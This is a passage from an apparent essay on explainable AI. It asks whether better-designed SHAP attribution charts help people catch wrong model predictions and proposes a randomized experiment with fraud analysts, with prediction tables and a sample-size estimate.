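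The reply is more convincing about an explanation's content than about how it is drawn. In an experiment by Martens and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues describe, people understood a model's reasoning much better from a written story than from the SHAP output behind it. A supporter of transfer would expect better presentation to help in this way, but the stories made no difference to whether people's decisions agreed with the model's. Because agreeing with the model is different from being accurate, this result does not rule out better decisions.

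Haag also found that the type of explanation had little influence on its effect. That counts against the idea that designers have been choosing the wrong type, although such an analysis would not separate good charts from bad ones of the same type.

The reply could also become impossible to refute if its supporters blame every failure on a badly designed explanation. They need to say before an experiment what a good design is, as Sanderson and colleagues did.

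### An experiment that could decide

One view is that attributions contain what operators need, and better design will let them use it. Another is that attributions lack the information needed to recognise a wrong prediction, so a better chart will only increase people's understanding of the model or their agreement with it.

A fair test would use professionals doing their usual work, for instance fraud analysts who see a model's recommendation to approve or decline each purchase. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of five displays:

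- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation with a standard SHAP chart, sorted by size
- the recommendation with an improved chart that has fixed positions, tested colours and a place beside the data it refers to
- the improved chart with the contributions from a different purchase
- the recommendation with evidence the analyst can check, such as how this purchase compares with the customer's earlier ones

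The researchers would choose the evidence after a pilot without explanations, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends. The pilot would show which mistakes analysts miss on their own, so the explanations could supply what the analysts lack. The other groups would also need the same evidence available somewhere, or the last group might do better simply because it had more data.

The two views predict different results:

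| Comparison | If the problem is design | If the problem is content |
|---|---|---|
| Improved chart against recommendation alone | Analysts follow more right recommendations and fewer wrong ones | They follow both more often, or neither changes |
| Improved chart against chart from another purchase | The correct contributions lead to better decisions | Little difference |
| Improved chart against evidence that analysts can check | Both help | Only the evidence helps analysts reject wrong recommendations |

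The chart from another purchase is a placebo, as were the random features in Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud experiment, which did as well as real explanations. The improved chart would have to do better than both the placebo and the recommendation alone.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes another way to isolate an explanation's effect, by revealing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages of the same decision. This shows how each person's answer changes, but it also gives people a second chance to think. Comparing separate groups avoids that problem and is closer to real work, where the score and the reasons usually appear together.

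Analysts would need several weeks with their display, because a fixed layout may help only once they have learned it. The study should use the model's real errors at their normal rate, and timing should start when the case appears. The researchers would report results separately for correct and incorrect recommendations, along with the consequences of the errors.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose analysts follow half of the wrong recommendations without an explanation, and a good display would cut this to 40 per cent. The experiment would need about 385 wrong recommendations per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the model is wrong in one case in five, that means more than 1,900 cases per group, and more still because decisions by the same analyst tend to be alike. A busy fraud team could review that many in its normal work, but the experiments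 on clinicians and analysts described here had far fewer wrong predictions for each display.
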